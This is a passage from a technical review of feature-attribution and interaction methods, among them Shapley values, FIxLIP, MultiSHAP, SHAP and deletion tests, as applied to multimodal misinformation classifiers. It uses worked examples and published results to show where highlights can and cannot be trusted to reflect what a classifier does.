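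The weighting also affects ordinary highlights, which give each player one score. FIxLIP can compute this score by adding p times each of the player's interactions to its separate effect. In the "Dam burst" post, the photograph gets 0.06 with p = 0.3, 0.10 with p = 0.5 and 0.14 with p = 0.7. The scores for all three players add up to 0.28, 0.40 and 0.52 respectively, while the actual difference between the full post and the empty one stays at 0.40. The totals can differ from it because weighted Banzhaf values lack the efficiency property, which makes Shapley values add up to the actual difference.

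Masking the image and caption independently makes sampling much faster. CLIP encodes them separately, so 1,000 masked versions of an image and 1,000 of its caption give a million similarity scores from 2,000 encodings. Baniecki and colleagues found that this made running the model more than 20 times faster and the whole calculation about 5 times faster. The same method would work for a misinformation classifier that encodes text and image separately and then joins the embeddings. It wouldn't work for a model like SceneGraMMi, whose transformer processes text tokens and image patches together.

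Even so, the number of pairs grows quickly. A picture with 196 patches and a caption with 30 tokens have 25,425 pairs. For larger models, one shortcut Baniecki and colleagues use is to keep only the 72 patches and tokens with the largest single scores, which leaves 2,556 pairs. This can discard the interactions the method is meant to find, because a word that raises the model's score beside some regions and lowers it beside others may have a single score near zero.

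### How FIxLIP performed

In one of their three evaluations of FIxLIP, Baniecki and colleagues used each explanation to choose which tokens and patches to keep or remove from 1,000 MSCOCO image-caption pairs, then measured how far the similarity rose or fell. FIxLIP found more effective sets of tokens and patches than the attention and gradient methods they tested. Setting p to 0.7 worked better when most of the input was still visible, and 0.3 worked better when most of it had been removed.

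They also checked whether each explanation correctly ranked randomly masked copies by similarity. FIxLIP did well, while the correlation for attention and gradient methods was only around 0.5. The test favours FIxLIP, because its numbers are fitted to predict the similarity of such copies.

The third test uses four ImageNet pictures joined into one, with a caption naming between one and four of the objects. A good explanation should link the word "banana" positively to the picture of the banana and negatively to the other pictures. The score is the share of total interaction strength that has the expected sign, averaged over 500 inputs. Random explanations score 0.25.

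| Explanation | One object named | Four objects named |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-ECLIP (gradients, no pairs) | 0.68 | 0.28 |
| Shapley values (no pairs) | 0.70 | 0.37 |
| XCLIP (only word-patch pairs) | 0.73 | 0.92 |
| FIxLIP with Shapley interactions | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| FIxLIP with p = 0.7 | 0.83 | 0.85 |

Methods that don't score word-patch pairs will struggle when a caption names several objects, because a patch showing a banana needs a high score for "banana" and a low one for "cat". The test therefore mostly confirms a known limitation. It gives no reason to prefer Banzhaf weights over Shapley weights, even though the Banzhaf version used about 2.1 million similarity scores per input and the Shapley version about 131,000. It also assumes that the model links each word to the right object, so a low test score can come from the model's mistakes rather than a flaw in the explanation.

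In one printed example, the caption describes a doll hanging between two parking meters, and the strongest interaction joins the token "doll" to an image patch where the word "dollar" appears. Baniecki and colleagues suggest that the model may be right for the wrong reasons. An ordinary highlight could colour both parts without showing that they act together. News photographs often contain signs, logos and captions, so a misinformation classifier could similarly match letters in the accompanying text to letters in the image.

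### Where pairwise scores fall short

Some comparisons involve more than two players. Suppose a classifier gives the Port Ellis post 0.90 only when "Port Ellis", "town hall" and the building are all visible, and 0.50 otherwise. The Shapley index gives each of the three pairs 0.20. No pair has any effect while the third player is masked, but a reader would wrongly conclude from these scores that each pair has some effect of its own. Neither MultiSHAP nor FIxLIP scores interactions among more than two players.

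An analyst could join "Port Ellis town hall" into one player, which would turn the three-way effect into a pair. *Explaining BiomedCLIP with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions Supported by Tree-Gram Parsing* (Rymarski, Rempała et al., 2026) groups words this way for medical images, where a tokenizer may split "saddle embolus" into four fragments. On captions longer than 30 words, FIxLIP on single tokens became unstable even with 50,000 masked copies. For two captions, its fit, adjusted for the number of terms, was worse than that of a constant prediction. Grouping words by grammar reduced the players to fewer than 15 and improved the adjusted fit.

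However, grouping removes detail. If "Port Ellis town hall" is one player, its interaction with the building can't show whether the classifier used the town's name or would react to any town hall.

Masking can make the interaction zero even when a classifier compares text and image. A black rectangle doesn't show a town hall, so the comparing classifier might treat the caption beside it as a mismatch and score the post 0.90. If the photograph alone and the empty post each still score 0.50, the interaction is 0.90 − 0.90 − 0.50 + 0.50 = 0.

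The scale of the verdict score can create interactions too. A logistic-regression head that adds separate contributions from the caption and the photograph has no interaction in log-odds. But if it gives a probability of 0.01 to an empty post, 0.10 to either part alone and 0.55 to both, the interaction in probability is 0.36, nearly as large as the comparing classifier's. *Quantifying Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Glioma Survival Prediction via InterSHAP* (2026) avoids a similar problem in a model of cancer survival by explaining the logarithm of the risk, and also checks its results with different replacements for missing data.

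Even a real interaction between a word and an image region may come from a shortcut. A classifier could have learned that the word "flood" beside floating cars usually means a fake post, without checking which town the photograph shows. If the photograph is replaced with a genuine one of floating cars in Port Ellis, the score should fall if the classifier checks the place, but not if it only learned the combination.

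Belsare, Nikhil and colleagues (2026) studied this distinction in *GridVQA-X*, using grids of coloured shapes and questions such as whether any red circle is left of a blue pentagon. They trained one model on data that required it to check positions, and another on data where it could ignore positions and just look for red circles. The shortcut model answered every question correctly on the kind of data it was trained on, but only 49% on data that required checking positions.

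MultiSHAP didn't expose the shortcut. It placed 68.9% of its attribution on the relevant shapes for the shortcut model, against 61.6% for the model that checked positions. It also highlighted red circles that were in the wrong place. Belsare and colleagues count this as unfaithful, because changing such a circle can't change the correct answer. That may be too strict, since MultiSHAP also uses copies with the pentagon hidden, and a model that normally checks positions might react to any red circle in those copies. A reader would still have had little chance of telling from the heatmaps which model checked positions.

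### Evidence from social-media posts

Neither Wang and Wang nor Baniecki and colleagues tested their method on misinformation data. Kim and colleagues tested theirs on a closer task, classifying tweets with images as hate speech or not. They masked the token-patch pairs with the highest estimated interactions and compared the drop in accuracy with the drop from masking random pairs of similarly important tokens and patches. Accuracy fell from 70.04% to 67.98% with the selected pairs and to 67.96% with the random ones, so the ranking did no better than random selection. The ranking did better on film posters and app screenshots. Kim and colleagues sampled only four coalitions per pair, which may have made the rankings noisy.

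InterSHAP, which treats the whole text and the whole image as players, has produced low interaction shares for memes. *InfMasking* (2026) reports shares of 0.25% and 3.81% on two collections of hateful and misogynous memes. These rose to 8.91% and 6.73% with a training method meant to encourage interaction. But under *MSCR*'s definition, the measure averages signed interactions over the dataset before taking the absolute value. A misinformation classifier with an interaction of 0.40 on mismatched posts and −0.40 on an equal number of matching ones would therefore get a share of zero, even though it compares text and image in every post.

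Some fake-news detectors produce their own interaction scores. *IMEX-FND* (Miao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents one with separate components for evidence found in only one input, evidence repeated in both, and evidence that appears only when the two are combined. For each post, the detector reports how much weight each component received. These weights aren't Shapley interactions and don't measure how the verdict would change without the combination. Together, the components supply only 30% of the blend that the final classifier receives, so a large weight on combined evidence could have little influence on the verdict.

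The *VERITE* benchmark, which shows true captions with their original photographs and again with out-of-context ones, would allow a direct test of MultiSHAP or FIxLIP. If a classifier detects the mismatch, interactions between the caption's names and the image should favour "fake" more strongly when the photograph is out of context. Masking the word-region pairs with the strongest interactions should then lower the classifier's "fake" score more than masking random pairs.

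## What mathematical results allow highlights to show

The "Dam burst" post showed that even a word's exact Shapley value can differ from the effect of deleting that word. A pair of two-player games shows how large the difference can be.

In the redundant-cue game, a classifier scores a caption 1 if it contains "flood", "water" or both, and 0 otherwise. When a caption contains both, each word gets a Shapley value of 0.5, yet deleting just one of them leaves the score at 1.

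In the cancelling-cue game, a photograph carries a news agency's logo and the caption credits the agency. The classifier scores the post 0.8 for "fake" if exactly one of these cues is present, perhaps because forgers often copy one and forget the other, and 0.5 if both or neither are present. Each cue adds 0.3 when it is added first and subtracts 0.3 when it is added second. These contributions average to zero, so neither cue is highlighted, even though deleting either one raises the score from 0.5 to 0.8.

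| | Redundant cues | Cancelling cues |
|---|---|---|
| Score with neither visible | 0 | 0.5 |
| Score with one visible | 1 | 0.8 |
| Score with both visible | 1 | 0.5 |
| Shapley value of each | 0.5 | 0 |
| Change in score when one is deleted | 0 | +0.3 |

Redundant cues also make rankings unstable. If "flood" and "water" nearly always occur together in the training data, two training runs may produce equally accurate classifiers, one relying mostly on "flood" and the other mostly on "water". *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are correlated like this, no method can rank all of them, match each model faithfully and keep the same ranking after retraining. A highlight that moves from one word to the other after retraining may therefore describe both models correctly.

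### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove a much more general result in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. Under conditions that SHAP and ordinary neural networks meet, someone who sees only an attribution can do no better than guess how the model responds to small changes in an input.

The proof requires the attribution method to be complete and linear. Completeness is another name for the efficiency property, which here means that the attributions sum to the difference between the model's score for the input and its average score over a baseline. The baseline may be a single reference input, such as a black image, or a whole dataset. Linearity means that if a model adds up separate functions, one for each feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get if its function were the whole model. Integrated gradients meets both requirements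 under mild conditions, and so does SHAP in its usual form, which fills in hidden features without regard to the visible ones.

The class of possible models must also include ones that behave in any way the user might ask about near the input and follow straight lines elsewhere. Common neural networks can do this, but linear models cannot, and attributions do reveal how linear models behave. Finally, part of the baseline must lie outside the range of changes the user is asking about, as a black image usually does.

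Bilodeau and colleagues treat the user's task as a hypothesis test. The user might want to know whether the score stays flat or rises when a logo becomes slightly brighter, and must decide from the attribution alone. Specificity is the user's chance of being right when the model is flat, and sensitivity is the chance of being right when it rises, each taken for the least favourable model of that kind. The theorem states that

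specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

so the two can never add up to more than 1. Tossing a coin already achieves that total, with 0.5 for each.

An example with a single feature, the logo's brightness from 0 (black) to 1, illustrates the idea behind the proof. The logo in the post has a brightness of 0.8, and the baseline is black. One model gives a constant score of 0.6 for any brightness between 0.7 and 0.9. In another, the score rises from 0.5 to 0.7 over that range and is 0.6 at 0.8. Both models give a black logo 0.3. With only one feature, completeness makes the attribution equal to the logo's score minus the baseline score, which is 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3 for both models. No rule for interpreting attributions can therefore distinguish the flat model from the rising one.

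This is easy to arrange because the score at black can be changed without changing the score near 0.8. If scores are unbounded, as on the log-odds scale, either model can be given any attribution. Linearity extends the construction to models with many features.

The theorem rules out a guarantee that covers every model in the class. Attributions may still be reliable for some trained classifiers, since training may tend to produce models whose behaviour near an input resembles their behaviour further away. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also ran experiments, training ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets (five of tabular data and three of small images) and computing attributions for 20 test examples per network. To establish the true behaviour, they moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in both directions. They then checked whether the attributions predicted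 which direction raised the score and whether the score was unusually sensitive to the feature.

SHAP and integrated gradients performed about as well as random guessing in almost all of these tests. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images every method was close to random guessing. The image tests treated single pixels as features, while SHAP estimated the pixels' Shapley values by masking blocks of pixels. These results therefore provide little evidence of how well a highlight predicts the effect of masking a whole building.

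### Players that are only present or absent

In most highlights, a word or image region has two states, visible and masked. Bilodeau and colleagues expect their proof to work for discrete features with "more than a few distinct values", which excludes features with only two. A visible word can only be changed by masking it, which moves it to the baseline, so the baseline no longer lies outside the range of interest. If a post had only one player, that player's Shapley value would be exactly the effect of masking it.

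With more players, the other coalitions can do what the score at black did in the brightness example. Masking player i in the full post is only one of the comparisons that its Shapley value averages, and it has a weight of 1/n:

φ_i = (1/n) × [effect of masking i in the full post] + [weighted effects in all other coalitions]

The theorem doesn't carry over here, but simple arithmetic leads to a similar conclusion. The effect of masking player i is the full score minus the score without i. For a post with 40 players, this effect makes up 2.5% of the average that defines i's Shapley value. If the classifier could give any score between 0 and 1 to any coalition, any Shapley value between −0.95 and 0.95 would be compatible with any masking effect from −1 to 1. Real classifiers tend to give similar scores to similar copies of a post, which should narrow the range of Shapley values compatible with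 a given masking effect, but experiments are needed to measure by how much.

The theorem's reasoning also applies again when someone asks how the score would change if a different word stood in the same place. Suppose a classifier gives the Port Ellis post 0.90 with any town's name in the caption, and 0.50 when a [MASK] token replaces the name. If the name affects the score in no other way, it gets a Shapley value of 0.40 and a bright highlight. This highlight doesn't show that the classifier checks which town is in the photograph, since any other town's name would also give 0.90.

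### Querying the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding what one wants to know about a model and then running it on inputs that answer that question. In their example, the model's score cannot change faster than its input, and a user wants to know whether changing a watermark's ten pixels by 5% can move the score by more than 1%. About 20,000 runs with random changes would detect such an effect more than 90% of the time and never raise a false alarm. By the same formula, five runs would be enough for one pixel, so the number of runs needed rises steeply with the number of pixels.

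Many questions about a post take far fewer runs to answer. In the cancelling-cue game, one extra run without the logo is enough to find the change of 0.3 that the highlight doesn't show. Ten runs, each with a different town name substituted into the caption, would give a good indication of whether the classifier's output depends on which town is mentioned. The edits still have to look natural.

### Which value function is the right one

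Researchers also disagree about what should replace a masked input. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, argue that this disagreement makes the uniqueness result meaningless in practice, because each value function has its own set of Shapley values.

Suppose a classifier looks only at whether the caption names a certain outlet, and gives 1 if it does and 0 if not. In the data, half of all posts have both the outlet's name in the caption and its logo in the photograph, and the other half have neither. For a post with both, the results depend on whether the replacement for a hidden cue has to fit the visible one:

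| | Replacement fits what is visible | Replacement drawn at random |
|---|---|---|
| Score with neither visible | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Score with only the name visible | 1 | 1 |
| Score with only the logo visible | 1 | 0.5 |
| Score with both visible | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value of the name | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Shapley value of the logo | 0.25 | 0 |

If the replacement has to fit, the logo gets half the credit even though the classifier doesn't use it. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) uses an example with this structure to argue on causal grounds for random replacement. A post's origin may explain both the name and the logo, but only the model's inputs cause its output. To measure an input's effect, an experimenter should therefore set that input and let the others vary as they usually do, without adjusting them to match.

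Janzing and colleagues also use this argument to defend the SHAP software, which uses random replacements to approximate the fitting ones in Lundberg and Lee's theory. They consider the approximation correct and the theory mistaken, and warn against "improving" the software by bringing it closer to the theory. They support this with simulations on linear models, in which random replacement came closer than fitting replacement did to the correct attribution, defined as a feature's weight times its distance from its average. But random replacement yields exactly this formula for a linear model, so the simulations illustrate their view more than they test it.

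Sundararajan and Najmi found the same problem with fitting replacements in a model of diabetes progression. The model used only three of ten features, but the other seven also received non-zero values. The problem is worse when data are rare. If every caption and every photograph in a collection is unique, either one identifies the post and so produces the full score alone. As in the redundant-cue game, the caption and the photograph then each get exactly half of the total, whatever the classifier does with them.

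Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, see drawbacks to both approaches. Credit for an unused feature can help an auditor who suspects that a model relies on a stand-in for something it shouldn't use, such as a postcode in place of race. Random replacement produces combinations that were absent from the training data, and the model's scores for them may be arbitrary. Kumar and colleagues point to an attack that exploits this weakness with a model that discriminates on realistic inputs but not on the artificial ones that KernelSHAP generates.

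Using a fixed stand-in, such as a black patch, avoids this choice. Sundararajan and Najmi call this Baseline Shapley and prove that it is the only attribution method that satisfies linearity, symmetry, the dummy property and two further requirements. Attributions must not depend on the units of measurement, and if raising a feature never lowers the score, raising it must never lower that feature's attribution. Replacing the last requirement with a different one singles out integrated gradients instead.

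Integrated gradients and baseline Shapley can disagree even with the same baseline. For a model that returns the smaller of two numbers, with a baseline of 0 for both and inputs of 5 and 1, integrated gradients gives all the credit to the 1. Baseline Shapley gives each number 0.5, because the output stays at 0 until both are present. (Sundararajan and Najmi print 2.5 and −1.5, which don't follow from their definition.) Neither division is obviously wrong, and neither theorem helps an analyst choose the baseline.

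### What people want to know

Kumar and colleagues also object to how Shapley values divide joint effects. If a model multiplies independent features that each average zero, every feature gets an equal share of the output, whatever the features' values. With inputs of 10 and 0.1, the output is 1 and each input gets 0.5. This equal split is reasonable for someone who wants to know what happens if an input is missing, since removing either one makes the expected output zero. But it doesn't help someone who wants to change the output, because adding 0.1 to the smaller input doubles the output, while adding 0.1 to the larger one raises it by 1%.

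Another objection comes from research showing that people usually explain why one thing happened rather than another, and that the explanation depends on the alternative. Shapley values explain why a post scored 0.90 rather than the average score or the score of a blank post. A moderator is more likely to wonder why the classifier flagged this post and not a similar one from the day before.

People also tend to prefer necessary causes. Kumar and colleagues describe beetles that grow long wings only at certain temperatures, and only if they have at least one of two mutations. In a beetle with both mutations, temperature is the better explanation, because either mutation alone would have been enough at that temperature. Shapley values would give 2/3 to temperature and 1/6 to each mutation, which ranks the necessary cause first but still credits two mutations that were not individually necessary.

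### Shapley values and logical relevance

*Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) compares Shapley values with a definition of relevance from logic. A set of features is sufficient if fixing their values guarantees the verdict, whatever values the other features take. A sufficient set is minimal if removing any feature makes it insufficient. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set.

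Their main example is a decision tree with four yes-or-no features, which can be restated as a rule for posts. A classifier labels a post "fake" if the account is unverified and exactly one of three warning signs is present. If there are no warning signs, it labels the post "real" whether or not the account is verified, so the account's status is irrelevant. Yet if all combinations of features are equally likely, the status of an unverified account with no warning signs has a Shapley value of 0.172 towards "fake", while the absence of each sign has a value of −0.120, so the irrelevant feature would get the brightest colour.

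The account's status scores so highly because the average includes cases in which the warning signs are unknown. With no other information, learning that the account is unverified doubles the chance of "fake" from 3/16 to 3/8. The highlight would mislead a moderator who wanted to know whether verifying the account would have changed the verdict.

Marques-Silva and Huang then checked all 65,534 non-constant rules with four yes-or-no features. In 61.7% of the rules, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one for at least one of the 16 possible inputs. Counting a rule after a single failure makes the problem look more common than it is. By their totals, the misranking affects about 10% of inputs, and an irrelevant feature ranks first for about 0.16%. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) constructs similar failures for rules with more features. These results don't establish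 how often trained classifiers misrank features, since most of these rules are unlike anything a classifier would learn from data.

Relevant features can also get a value of zero. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) describes a two-feature model in which one feature alone guarantees the output. That feature raises the expected output by 0.25 when it comes first and lowers it by 0.25 when it comes second, so it gets zero, as the logo did in the cancelling-cue game, while the other feature, which is irrelevant, gets 0.25.

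Létoffé and colleagues attribute these failures to the value function rather than to Shapley's formula, and propose a different value function based on logical sufficiency. For instance, if a coalition is worth 1 when it guarantees the verdict and 0 otherwise, the absence of each warning sign gets 1/3 and the account's status gets 0.

*Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020), which predates this critique, argues that Shapley values and minimal sufficient sets are equally valid standards for different purposes. Shapley values describe average importance in the neighbourhood of an input, while minimal sufficient sets describe which features the model uses for that input in isolation. On this view, the two definitions give different results for the decision tree, but this doesn't prove either of them wrong.

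The logical definition would also be hard to apply to captions and photographs. It requires the verdict to stay the same under every possible replacement of the words and pixels that are not held fixed. A neural network's verdict will often change under some strange replacement unless almost the whole post is fixed. Nearly every word would then count as relevant, which would not help a moderator much. Marques-Silva and Huang list the amount of computation required among the drawbacks of their approach.

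### What the axioms guarantee

Some of what a highlight shows comes from the axioms rather than the classifier. The classifier from the previous section that compares caption and photograph gains 0.40 only when both are visible, so symmetry gives each 0.20. Lundberg and Lee concluded that their rules imply this split without a separate symmetry requirement, but Sundararajan and Najmi disprove this with a counterexample. If an analyst always revealed the players in the same order, say caption first, and recorded what each one added, the results would satisfy all of Lundberg and Lee's rules, but the photograph would get the entire 0.40. The equal colours therefore reflect a decision to treat the two players alike and are not evidence that the classifier gives them equal weight.

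The dummy property supports a firmer conclusion. Since a player that never changes the score gets zero, a player with a non-zero value must change the score in at least one coalition. A Shapley value is an average of score changes, and an average can't exceed its largest term, so the value of 0.25 for "burst" in the "Dam burst" post means that adding the word raised the score by at least 0.25 in some masked copy. For estimated values, this holds only within sampling error. It also fails when replacements have to fit the visible content, as the unused logo with a value of 0.25 shows. With a fixed stand-in, the inference is sound, but the masked copy where the score changed may be almost entirely blank.

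Highlights can support a stronger conclusion if interactions are small. If players interact only in pairs, the effect of deleting a player from the full post equals its Shapley value plus half the sum of its interactions. For "burst", this gives 0.25 + (0.10 + 0.20)/2 = 0.40, which is the drop in the score when the word is masked. If there are no interactions, the Shapley value equals the deletion effect, and Kumar and colleagues accept that Shapley values match intuition for additive models. But Shapley values alone can't show that a model is close to additive. *InstaSHAP* (2025) shows that two different functions can have indistinguishable SHAP values even when someone varies each feature in turn. To read colours as deletion effects, an analyst therefore has to measure the interactions separately, or delete the words and run the classifier again.

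## Controlled tests of whether highlights match the model

An experimenter can test a highlight by removing the coloured parts of a post and running the classifier again. A stricter test uses a classifier for which the experimenter already knows the right highlight, usually because they planted a cue in its training data.

### Deletion tests

Comprehensiveness is the drop in the verdict score when the experimenter removes the top-ranked parts of a post. Sufficiency is the drop when the experimenter keeps only those parts. A good highlight has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. Low sufficiency is better because a small drop means the kept parts were enough.

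In the "Dam burst" post, Shapley values rank "burst" first, the photograph second and "dam" third. Removing "burst" lowers the score from 0.90 to 0.50, so its comprehensiveness is 0.40. With only "burst" visible, the score is 0.60, so its sufficiency is 0.30. Keeping the photograph as well raises the score to 0.80 and improves sufficiency to 0.10.

A deletion curve plots the score as the experimenter removes the parts one by one, starting with the highest-ranked. The faster the score falls, the better the ranking.

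| Parts removed | Shapley order | Reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| one | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| two | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| all three | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Average drop | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| Area under the curve | 0.57 | 0.70 |

An insertion curve starts from the empty post and adds the parts in the same order. Here it rises from 0.50 to 0.60, 0.80 and then 0.90. A larger area under the curve is better.

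Redundant cues such as "flood" and "water" can make a correct highlight fail the test, because comprehensiveness stays at zero until both words are removed. Experimenters therefore usually average the score over several cut-offs, such as the top 1%, 5% and 20% of words.

Deletion tests also cannot distinguish a relevant cue from a shortcut. If a detector relies on the word "Reuters", a highlight on that word will score very well.

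### Results for text and multimodal models

In *Trust Oriented Explainable AI for Fake News Detection*, Siwek, Stankowski and Stodolski (2026) compared SHAP, LIME and integrated gradients on two text-only detectors. One is an LSTM, which processes an article word by word and keeps a running memory. The other is a convolutional network (CNN), which detects telling five-word phrases. The researchers replaced the top-ranked tokens with padding tokens and measured how much the score changed.

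| Detector | Method | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Average drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | SHAP | 0.086 | 0.491 | 0.473 |
| LSTM | LIME | 0.007 | 0.508 | 0.440 |
| LSTM | Integrated gradients | 0.014 | 0.503 | 0.441 |
| CNN | SHAP | 0.127 | 0.399 | 0.528 |
| CNN | LIME | 0.173 | 0.226 | 0.616 |
| CNN | Integrated gradients | 0.287 | 0.201 | 0.650 |

SHAP did best on the LSTM and integrated gradients on the CNN, so the choice of method should depend on the model. Siwek and colleagues also conclude that all three methods capture the core of the decision about equally well. That conclusion would need a comparison with a random ranking, which their tables don't include.

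The LSTM figures are hard to reconcile. For LIME, the score dropped by an average of 0.440 as the top words were removed one by one, but by only 0.007 once they were all gone. If both measures used the same words, the score must have recovered almost completely by the last removal. The printed formulas also use the probability of "real" for every article. Removing the top words from a fake article should raise that probability, so an average over real and fake articles would partly cancel out.

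SHAP also used fewer masked copies of each article than LIME, 100 compared with about 1,000. An article could have up to 750 tokens, and 100 runs cannot determine 750 separate values, so SHAP's weaker results on the CNN may come from too few samples. Every real article in the data came from Reuters, so a high score could simply mean that a method had found traces of the agency's style.

In *LEMON*, Qin, Sloan and colleagues (2026) ran a deletion test on two multimodal models, CLIP and LXMERT, using questions about photographs. They compared their own method, also called LEMON, with MM-SHAP and DIME. LEMON is a version of LIME that fits one linear model to text and image together, with a penalty that can drop single parts or a whole modality. DIME uses LIME to explain the separate and joint effects of text and image.

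| Model | Method | Average drop | Correlation between repeated runs | Seconds per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | DIME | 1.28 | 0.92 | 61.3 |
| CLIP | LEMON | 1.10 | 0.68 | 7.5 |
| CLIP | MM-SHAP | 0.76 | 0.72 | 9.8 |
| LXMERT | DIME | 1.41 | 0.55 | 42.6 |
| LXMERT | LEMON | 1.37 | 0.60 | 20.6 |
| LXMERT | MM-SHAP | 0.99 | 0.69 | 30.7 |

The drops are in the models' raw answer scores, so they can exceed 1. MM-SHAP came last on both models. On CLIP, though, the drops had standard deviations of 2.5 to 2.9 across questions, far larger than the gaps between methods. Removing the parts ranked most important probably raised the score for many questions. MM-SHAP's rankings also changed noticeably when the researchers reran it on the same question.

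Qin and colleagues also give an example question about bad breath, for which they praise LEMON for highlighting the mouth and teeth. LXMERT answered this question wrongly, so there is no particular reason to expect a faithful highlight to fall there.

### How masking changes the result

When deleting words lowers a classifier's score, those words may have mattered, or the classifier may have reacted to an input unlike anything in its training data. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (Delaunay, 2026) gives an idea of how much this matters. It audits language models that return probabilities for a fixed list of answers in a single step, though none of its tasks involves misinformation or images.

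Delaunay measured comprehensiveness for 100 inputs to the smallest model, once with the top-ranked words deleted and once with each replaced by the text "[MASK]". The two tasks were judging whether one sentence follows from another and rating the urgency of invented hospital notes.

| Task | Ranking | Words deleted | Words replaced with [MASK] |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs | KernelSHAP | 0.658 | 0.584 |
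| Sentence pairs | LIME | 0.663 | 0.577 |
| Sentence pairs | Random | 0.195 | 0.297 |
| Hospital notes | KernelSHAP | 0.453 | 0.426 |
| Hospital notes | LIME | 0.464 | 0.406 |
| Hospital notes | Random | 0.056 | 0.111 |

With [MASK], removing random words looked about 50% more damaging on the sentence pairs and twice as damaging on the hospital notes. The words were no more important than before, so the unfamiliar symbol probably caused the extra drop. On the sentence pairs, KernelSHAP's lead over a random ranking shrank from 0.46 to 0.29. LIME and KernelSHAP also reversed order on both tasks, though the differences between them were small. Deleting words isn't neutral either, because it leaves broken sentences.

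Deleting features from the test inputs leaves gaps that are unfamiliar to the model, and one remedy is to retrain it on inputs with the same kind of gaps. The ROAR benchmark does this by deleting the top-ranked features from both the training and test data and training a new model. In the ROAR results that *Position* (2026) summarises, many popular attribution methods did no better than random rankings, and the order of the methods varied by dataset. But the new model may rely on different cues from the original. If "flood" and "water" each predict the label, the new model can use "water" when "flood" is deleted and lose no accuracy, even if the original relied on "flood" alone.

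A developer can instead train the model on masked inputs from the start, as Madsen and colleagues at the company Guide Labs did with their language model Steerling-8B. They masked each token with a probability anywhere between 0 and 1 and trained the model to restore what was missing. The training texts therefore ranged from nearly complete to nearly empty, so masking a word later does not give the model an unfamiliar kind of input.

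The same idea needs care with out-of-context posts such as the Port Ellis one, because masking the photograph leaves an accurate caption. If the masked copy keeps the label "fake", the classifier can fit that label only by learning something irrelevant about the caption. The developer would have to relabel such copies or leave them out.

### Tests that share a method's assumptions

KernelSHAP and LIME fit their scores to a classifier's output on masked copies of the input, and a deletion test also measures the output on masked copies. This similarity gives masking methods an advantage over gradients and attention in the test, and it can hide an error that the method and the test share.

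Suppose a classifier's score for "fake" falls from 0.90 to 0.70 whenever a black square covers the middle of the photograph, whatever is underneath. KernelSHAP with black patches will highlight the middle, and a deletion test with black patches will confirm the 0.20 drop. Filling the same area with realistic background might leave the score at 0.90. In that case, a gradient method that didn't highlight the middle would do worse on the deletion test, even though the picture's content there didn't affect the score.

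Smaller advantages of this kind appear in the studies above. In the comparison by Siwek and colleagues, integrated gradients start from a text made only of padding tokens, and the test also replaced words with padding tokens. LEMON and DIME shared their image regions and masking settings, while MM-SHAP used its own, so its low scores may be due more to those settings than to Shapley values.

The choice of scale has a similar effect. Delaunay also ran KernelSHAP on log-odds instead of probabilities. Across four models, this version beat ordinary KernelSHAP when the test measured drops in log-odds (adjusted p = 0.004), but not when it measured drops in probability (p = 0.606).

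An experimenter can reduce the advantage by testing with a different replacement from the one used to compute the highlight. For Port Ellis, the experimenter might put another town's name in the caption or edit the image to show a different building.

### How often attribution methods disagree

Explanation methods often disagree, so a developer who compares several of them instead of running a deletion test may find little agreement to rely on. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four datasets and found median rank correlations below 0.5 between methods that people widely treat as interchangeable. (A rank correlation is 1 when two rankings are identical and around 0 when they are unrelated.) LIME, KernelSHAP and integrated gradients were among the methods that often contradicted each other.

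Methods may agree better on which features matter than on their order. On credit-risk data, *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) found that SHAP and LIME shared eight of their top ten features. The correlation between their rankings of those eight was only 0.43 on one common measure, which isn't distinguishable from chance with so few features. LIME's top feature ranked eleventh in SHAP. If the same holds for posts, readers should give more weight to which words are highlighted than to which word is brightest. Averaging the two rankings doesn't solve the problem, because it produces a third ranking that neither method supports.

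Two methods can disagree without either being wrong. *GRANITE* (2026) traces disagreement mainly to how methods divide joint effects and how they treat features that tend to occur together. For example, Shapley values and simple subtraction gave the "Dam burst" photograph different scores because they divide joint effects differently. *GRANITE* proposes splitting the data into regions where such effects are small, so that the methods agree within each region.

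*Local Additive Feature Attribution* argues that disagreement between methods is informative about their reliability only when they share a value function, a baseline and a way of changing the input. By that standard, the most informative comparison is between repeated runs of one method. Delaunay compared KernelSHAP's rankings for ten inputs with rankings from 1,024 masked copies. On questions with several possible answers, the average correlation was 0.67 with 128 copies and 0.84 with 512. Some of the disagreement attributed to differences between methods may therefore be sampling noise.

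Changing the classifier can affect highlights as much as changing the explanation method does. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) applied SHAP to different kinds of model that made the same predictions and found that their attributions could still differ. Similarly, highlights can move between correlated words when a model is retrained.

### Detectors that learned their news sources

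*Explainable Misinformation Detection from Text* (Bašić, Fuckner and Wiggers, 2022) came close, with real news, to a test in which the experimenter already knows what the right highlight looks like. It used NELA-GT-2019, a collection of 1.12 million articles from 260 news sources. Each article takes its label from its source, so a detector can do well by recognising the outlet.

The researchers split the data in two ways to test whether detectors did this. The random split allowed articles from the same outlet in both the training and test data, while the other split kept each outlet's articles in only one of them.

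| Detector | Random split | Separate outlets | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on words and short phrases | 83.8% | 74.5% | 9.3 points |
| DistilBERT, a small language model | 91.3% | 75.4% | 15.9 points |

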